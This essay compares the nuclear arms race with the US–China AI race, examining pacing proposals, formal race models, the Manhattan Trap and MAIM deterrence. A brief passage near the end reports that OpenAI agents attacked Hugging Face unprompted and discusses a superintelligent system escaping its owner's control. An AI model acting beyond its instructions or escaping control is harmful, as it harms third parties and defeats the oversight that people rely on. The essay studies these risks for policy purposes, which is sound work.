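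Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, accepts that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. Suppose, for illustration, that American developers are one year ahead. If they slow to half speed and the Chinese do not, the Chinese will catch up in two years. The Americans will have made one year's progress by then, so slowing down will have gained them one year. If they slow to three-quarters speed, they will keep their lead for four years but make three years' progress, so they will again gain one year. Whatever speed they choose, they can gain only as much time as the length of their lead.

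The Americans can gain more time if China slows down too. If chip controls held Chinese developers to three-quarters speed, the Americans could work at half speed for four years and gain two years. This helps explain why Amodei wants both pacing and export controls. He also wants better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's answers), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

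The American lead over China is hard to measure. Arbel and Tokson point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI released its first one in September 2024. With a four-month lead, the Americans could not slow down by a year on their own and stay ahead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is now too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead.

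The other company heads supported Amodei, at least in general terms. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to let in outside evaluators, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Alberto says Hassabis also backed Amodei. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

The American government would not slow down. Shortly before the essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

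Bessent's argument is strongest against an American pause that China does not join. It is much weaker against Amodei's second step, which would slow American developers only as far as their lead allows, and he does not address the third step. Bessent also treated China's behaviour as fixed, although the United States can try to change it. Within weeks the United States had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

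The Chinese reaction resembled the Soviet reaction to the Baruch Plan. Alberto reports that the state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of governing AI. Some Americans were also suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that the company calling for restraint was winning the race and preparing to go public. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A leader who proposes restraint may be sincere, but rivals have good reason to ask whether the proposal would preserve that leader's advantage.

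In November Amodei outlined a possible law that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. He still opposed a complete halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He therefore still supports a race between countries to build AI first, though he has rejected one between companies.

### The bomb as a warning

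In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield expects well-meaning people to become convinced that a dangerous rival might reach AGI first. They might then press for a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which he estimates would cost about $84 billion a year. If the rival was not racing, the programme would only bring the danger closer. He finds the AI community worryingly similar to RAND in the 1950s, including in having people who don't pay into their pensions. He wants experts to check that a race exists, be wary of secrecy and not give up their influence too easily.

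Proponents have a fairly good answer to the first point. The Allies knew almost nothing about the German bomb programme, whereas anyone can use DeepSeek's models and compare them with American ones. This shows that Chinese companies are competing, but it is weaker evidence of whether the Chinese government would run a crash programme of its own, the question American officials got wrong about Soviet missiles.

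Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes a related objection without using the bomb. She argues that people can race even when winning is not in their interest. In her analogy, rival cities hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. A city has no good reason to join in just because others are doing it. Proponents can reply that a careful city would inspect its horse first, which is roughly what Amodei wants the evaluators to do. That works only if the inspection is reliable, and Pachocki and Hubinger both doubt that anyone can yet do it well enough.

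In *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, Michael Posner (2026), a professor of ethics and finance at New York University, describes Manhattan Project scientists who knew the risks better than anyone but had no power to limit the bomb's use, and he sees AI researchers raising similar alarms now. Today's scientists are in a stronger position in one respect. Although neither Szilard nor Amodei could bind a president, Amodei could admit outside evaluators to Anthropic without asking anyone, while Szilard needed Truman to act on his petition, which never reached him.

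Gwern asks the hardest question for proponents, which is what comes after winning. He thinks the United States could well reach AGI a year or two before China, which would then start its own crash programme. He lists what the winner might do with that lead, including sabotaging Chinese AI by hacking, bombing the mainland, sharing the technology, or just enjoying a year of very fast economic growth. He does not accept "ask the AGIs" as an answer, since they would have to choose from the same options. Arbel and Tokson argue similarly that the race does not end unless the winner is prepared to disable the loser permanently.

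One reply is that self-improving AI could turn a short lead into a lasting one. Arbel and Tokson answer that progress usually meets diminishing returns, and that chips and electricity would become the limits. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI that powerful.

Amodei gives a better answer to Gwern in his essays, which is to use the lead for safety research and bargaining with China. In 1946, American officials hoped to trade their nuclear lead for international control, but the Soviets objected that they would have to give up their secrets while the Americans kept their bombs. China could make a similar objection now, because Amodei would keep the export controls in place during the negotiations.

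## Does the nuclear record support building frontier AI first?

Amodei would use a lead in AI for safety research and for bargaining with China. His plan, like any version of the "better us first" argument, depends on four assumptions.

1. A worse developer would otherwise get there first.
2. The leader stays ahead long enough for the lead to be useful.
3. The leader spends that time on safety.
4. The leader can persuade or force others to accept limits.

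Each of these has a counterpart in the history of the bomb. The evidence from AI is more limited, and some of it comes from mathematical models.

### Is there a rival?

The Americans raced against a German bomb project that never came close to a weapon, and later against a Soviet missile force that barely existed. Commercial competition in AI is real, but it is less clear that the Chinese government wants to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues (2026) think it does not yet appear bent on doing so and warn the United States against provoking it. An American crash programme could provoke China, much as Hiroshima provoked the Soviet Union. Arbel and Tokson describe this spiral, in which each country takes the other's spending as a sign of hostile intent.

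Mistakes about a rival may also be harder to correct than they were in 1961, when American intelligence could count four Soviet missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI this way, and that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments could study the same models and disagree about who was ahead.

### How long does a lead last?

The United States was the only atomic power for four years, but its leads in later weapons were shorter. Ord estimates that even if an AI developer guarded its work as closely as Los Alamos did, its key ideas would leak in "roughly 2 months to 2 years". He concludes that developers cannot get to powerful AI first and then make it safe just before it becomes dangerous, because rivals close behind would leave them almost no time. His estimate rests mainly on the success of Soviet spying, and he concedes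 that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, such as willing recruits among Western communists.

| Technology | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 3 years |
| Intercontinental missiles ready to launch | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | About 1 year |
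| AI reasoning model | OpenAI, September 2024 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | 4 months |

Anyone could download DeepSeek's reasoning model but not OpenAI's, so the gap between closed and open models was also about four months in this case. The leading companies are closer still. Arbel and Tokson wrote in May 2026 that these companies were changing places on the leaderboards every month. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) reports that two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, think the United States and China are probably only months apart.

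Rivals can catch up quickly without stealing anything. OpenAI revealed little about how its reasoning model worked, but the release showed that the approach could succeed, and other companies then redirected their work towards it. Hiroshima likewise showed other governments that an atomic bomb could work. Rivals can also train their own models on another model's answers. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic documented three Chinese companies doing this with Claude, through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

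Leads in manufacturing last longer than leads in ideas. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips. Leaders in both have stayed ahead for decades because the work needs huge investment and skills that nobody can learn from a paper. This suggests that an American lead in chips could outlast one in ideas, although a better algorithm can reduce the number of chips a rival needs.

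Hendrycks and Khoja think a short lead could become permanent once AI systems can do AI research without human help. If they are right, a four-month lead might be enough to win, but it would not be enough time to make the result safe. People would also be doing the least supervision during the most dangerous part of the work.

### Would the leader spend the lead on safety?

The United States built more than 25,000 nuclear weapons before it ordered the first code locks for those in Europe. The AI developer Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used a simple model to explain why even developers who fear a disaster may cut corners.

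In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

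Suppose there are two hostile teams (*e* = 1) that know each other's capabilities, and one is ahead by 0.5. If the leader took every precaution, the other team could win by cutting its own safety to just below 0.5. That would give it almost an even chance of success, when losing would give it nothing. The leader prevents this by cutting its safety to 0.5, because the other team could then win only by taking no precautions at all, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader wins, but with a 50 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is

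*s* = lead / *e*,

up to a maximum of 1. If hostility falls to 0.5, the same lead allows complete safety. Halving hostility therefore helps as much as doubling the lead.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level. Cutting it by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance at

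*s* = μ / (*en*),

again up to 1. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ = 2, to give the chance of a disaster.

| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More hostility never makes a disaster less likely. More teams usually don't either, except when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own strength. With μ = 10 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

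Information adds to the danger because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. During the missile gap, ignorance made the Americans build more because officials badly overestimated their rivals, whereas the teams in the model are right about theirs on average. The model's result is therefore a poor argument against inspections, which can correct such mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder the trust that teams need to reach an agreement.

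A careful company that joins the race adds a team, which in this model usually makes things worse. Anthropic could fairly object that every team in the model wants the same things, so none can care more about safety than the others. But a company that did care more would still have to take less care than it wanted in order to stay ahead of a close and hostile rival. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a careful rival would have followed this advice.

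Even successful safety research can increase the risk of disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. The most powerful version gives a state the best chance of winning but also carries the highest chance of a disaster that harms both.

In one of their examples, hostility is fairly low, at 0.3, and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of more than about 20 per cent, both states wait until the follower has caught up and then deploy a weaker, safer version. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Calculating from their figures, I find that if research cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent, the chance of the race ending in disaster would rise from about 4 to about 17 per cent, because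 both states would now deploy their most powerful version instead of waiting to use a safer one. Kennedy's locks had a similar effect on the bombs in Europe.

The effect disappears once the technology is safe enough, and it disappears sooner between more hostile rivals because they would have gambled anyway. It is therefore a reason to agree on when to deploy a system, but not a reason to stop safety research.

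Hatz reads the same paper as showing that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, but Stafford and colleagues found this only in some cases. A follower that is far behind or not very hostile waits, and a clear lead is then safer than a tie. A hostile follower that is fairly close cuts corners while it is behind and becomes more careful once it has caught up. A clear lead made the 1950s safer partly because the Soviet Union was so far behind. An American lead in AI of a few months over a hostile China might instead increase the danger.

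### Could the leader bind others?

The United States could not use its nuclear monopoly to secure international control of nuclear weapons. Some writers on AI think that trying to lead in AI would itself start a war or make an agreement harder to reach.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act to protect themselves. To be decisive, the advantage would have to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, so Russia and China would have good reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the work was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike that they hoped would not lead to all-out war.

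Secrecy would not help much. If spying succeeds, the rival keeps pace, and if it fails, the rival has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman think that a country could avoid the danger of attack only if its rival did not understand what was at stake, if it could hide the whole project, or if the rival still expected to win. A rival that did not understand the stakes would not be racing, and a project that needed so many chips and so much electricity would be hard to hide. A rival that still expects to win must be close behind, which leaves the leader no spare time for safety.

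They add two dangers for a country that wins the race. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers would threaten its owner's survival if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's courts and legislature, so the United States might lose its democracy while trying to defend it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is the better choice if

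10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*),

which is true when *q* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. On these figures, a little trust is enough, and inspections could supply it.

The conclusion depends heavily on what winning is worth. If the only country to race got 9 instead of 2, each country would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other would hold back before restraint became the better choice. If it got 11, racing would be the better choice whatever the other did. Bessent and other American officials talk as if winning is worth more than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman are more persuasive about what governments should want than about what they do want. Their case is strongest against people who believe that superintelligence would be all-powerful, because such a technology would also be the most dangerous to lose control of or to let a rival see coming.

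Other writers would use the threat of attack to keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, in which the great powers deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises the proposed methods as cyberattacks on data centres, or even physical strikes on computing facilities and power plants. Hendrycks and Khoja regard fully automated AI research as the clearest red line. They want governments to agree on escalation steps, and eventually on inspections, so that countries do not have to guess when an attack is coming.

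The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state threatens to destroy a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. This is closer to the preventive strikes on Soviet atomic plants that American officials discussed and rejected. Such strikes may be more tempting now, because in Powell's model of preventive war an attack becomes more attractive as the expected losses from fighting fall, and a cyberattack would bring far smaller losses than a war in Europe would have in 1950. Data centres are also easier to find than Soviet plants were. They cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, developers cannot easily put them underground.

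Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a country which stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push a determined country to use slower, less risky methods and to spend money on protection. David Abecassis thinks that automated research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts predict months or years. They accept that bad intelligence could provoke an early attack, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence.

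*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) questions whether countries would carry out threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects. Such threats have to be credible, with red lines that are clear and possible to monitor. But bombing a data centre would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China, and countries have usually carried out sabotage in wartime. The nuclear record partly supports this doubt. Stalin built his bomb during the American monopoly, when the United States could have threatened his plants and chose not to.

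If MAIM did work, it would also undermine the argument for building first, because the United States could not race ahead without inviting sabotage from China. It is better understood as a way to prevent anyone from winning the race.

The leader might instead offer something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows that a follower may agree not to pursue a dangerous technology if the leader shares other discoveries with it. The agreement is self-enforcing because each side would lose by breaking it. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, it holds only if the gap between leader and follower is of certain sizes. The United States offered a bargain of this kind in 1946, but the offer failed.

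Controlling supplies is another way to bind other countries. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. Ord notes that this control could not last, because low-grade ore is plentiful. Advanced chips are easier to control, since only a few factories can make them. Hatz describes a proposal by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, "Chips for Peace", in which leading countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and withhold chips from countries that did not take part.

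Hatz also reports that Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The treaty dates from 1968, nineteen years after the American monopoly ended. If the same is true of AI, rough equality may be more useful than a lead for reaching an agreement, even though the leading country has more to offer.

### What the comparison leaves out

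Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is useful throughout the economy, easier to hide, and mostly the work of private companies. Hatz replies that the comparison is useful even if the two are not alike. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, provides warnings from failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals such as international control easier to discuss. Finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. But none of these uses supports the inference that the world would survive an American superintelligence because it survived an American bomb.

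The most important difference between a bomb and an AI is that a bomb does not pursue goals. An accident could set a bomb off, but it could not copy itself or resist its owner. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without being asked, even though they were far from superintelligent. Rendall and colleagues call loss of control the new danger in an AI race, since earlier races also carried the risks of being overtaken and stumbling into war. Loss of control weakens the case for a responsible owner, because good intentions help little if the owner cannot control the system.

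The Manhattan Project had one comparable fear. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations turned out to be flawed, though some physicists worried until the Trinity test. Arthur Compton later said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The physicists could study the danger with known laws of physics, but AI researchers have no equivalent calculation.

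Katzke and Futerman show why a government might build anyway. Suppose the United States expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it expects a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which would lead either to a loss of control or to Chinese domination. A government that thinks these outcomes are equally bad will build. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent would reverse the decision, and so would evidence that the risk of losing control of the American system was 30 per cent. In 1942 better intelligence about Germany could have changed the calculation. For AI, the government also needs to know how likely it is to lose control of its own system.

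Restraint is more expensive with AI than it was with the bomb, because AI companies earn money by letting millions of people use their models, while few people outside the military lost anything when an American bomb stayed in storage. Each release also helps competitors learn. The benefits of AI are a serious reason to build useful AI without delay, but not a reason for one country or company to build the most powerful system first. Katzke and Futerman note that if AI spreads gradually through the economy, as electricity and steam did, other countries could probably keep rough military parity with the leader.

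AI has also not yet caused a shock comparable to Hiroshima. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's finding that the shock of the bomb led governments between 1944 and 1951 to take seriously proposals that would normally have seemed naive. The Hugging Face attack helped change Amodei's mind, but it did not persuade Trump or Bessent. Even if the lesson of 1945 made the nuclear age safer, we cannot assume that a similar lesson about AI will come in time, or that people would still be in control afterwards.

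A careful leader might show how dangerous AI can be without a disaster, by demonstrating what its most dangerous systems can do under controlled conditions. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for working at the frontier, and Franck's committee wanted a similar demonstration of the bomb. Koch and Wells's survey gives some reason to think that a written account can change minds, but their readers knew that the bomb had already destroyed two cities. People who read about a dangerous AI system have to decide whether to believe a company that sells AI when it warns of a catastrophe that has never happened.
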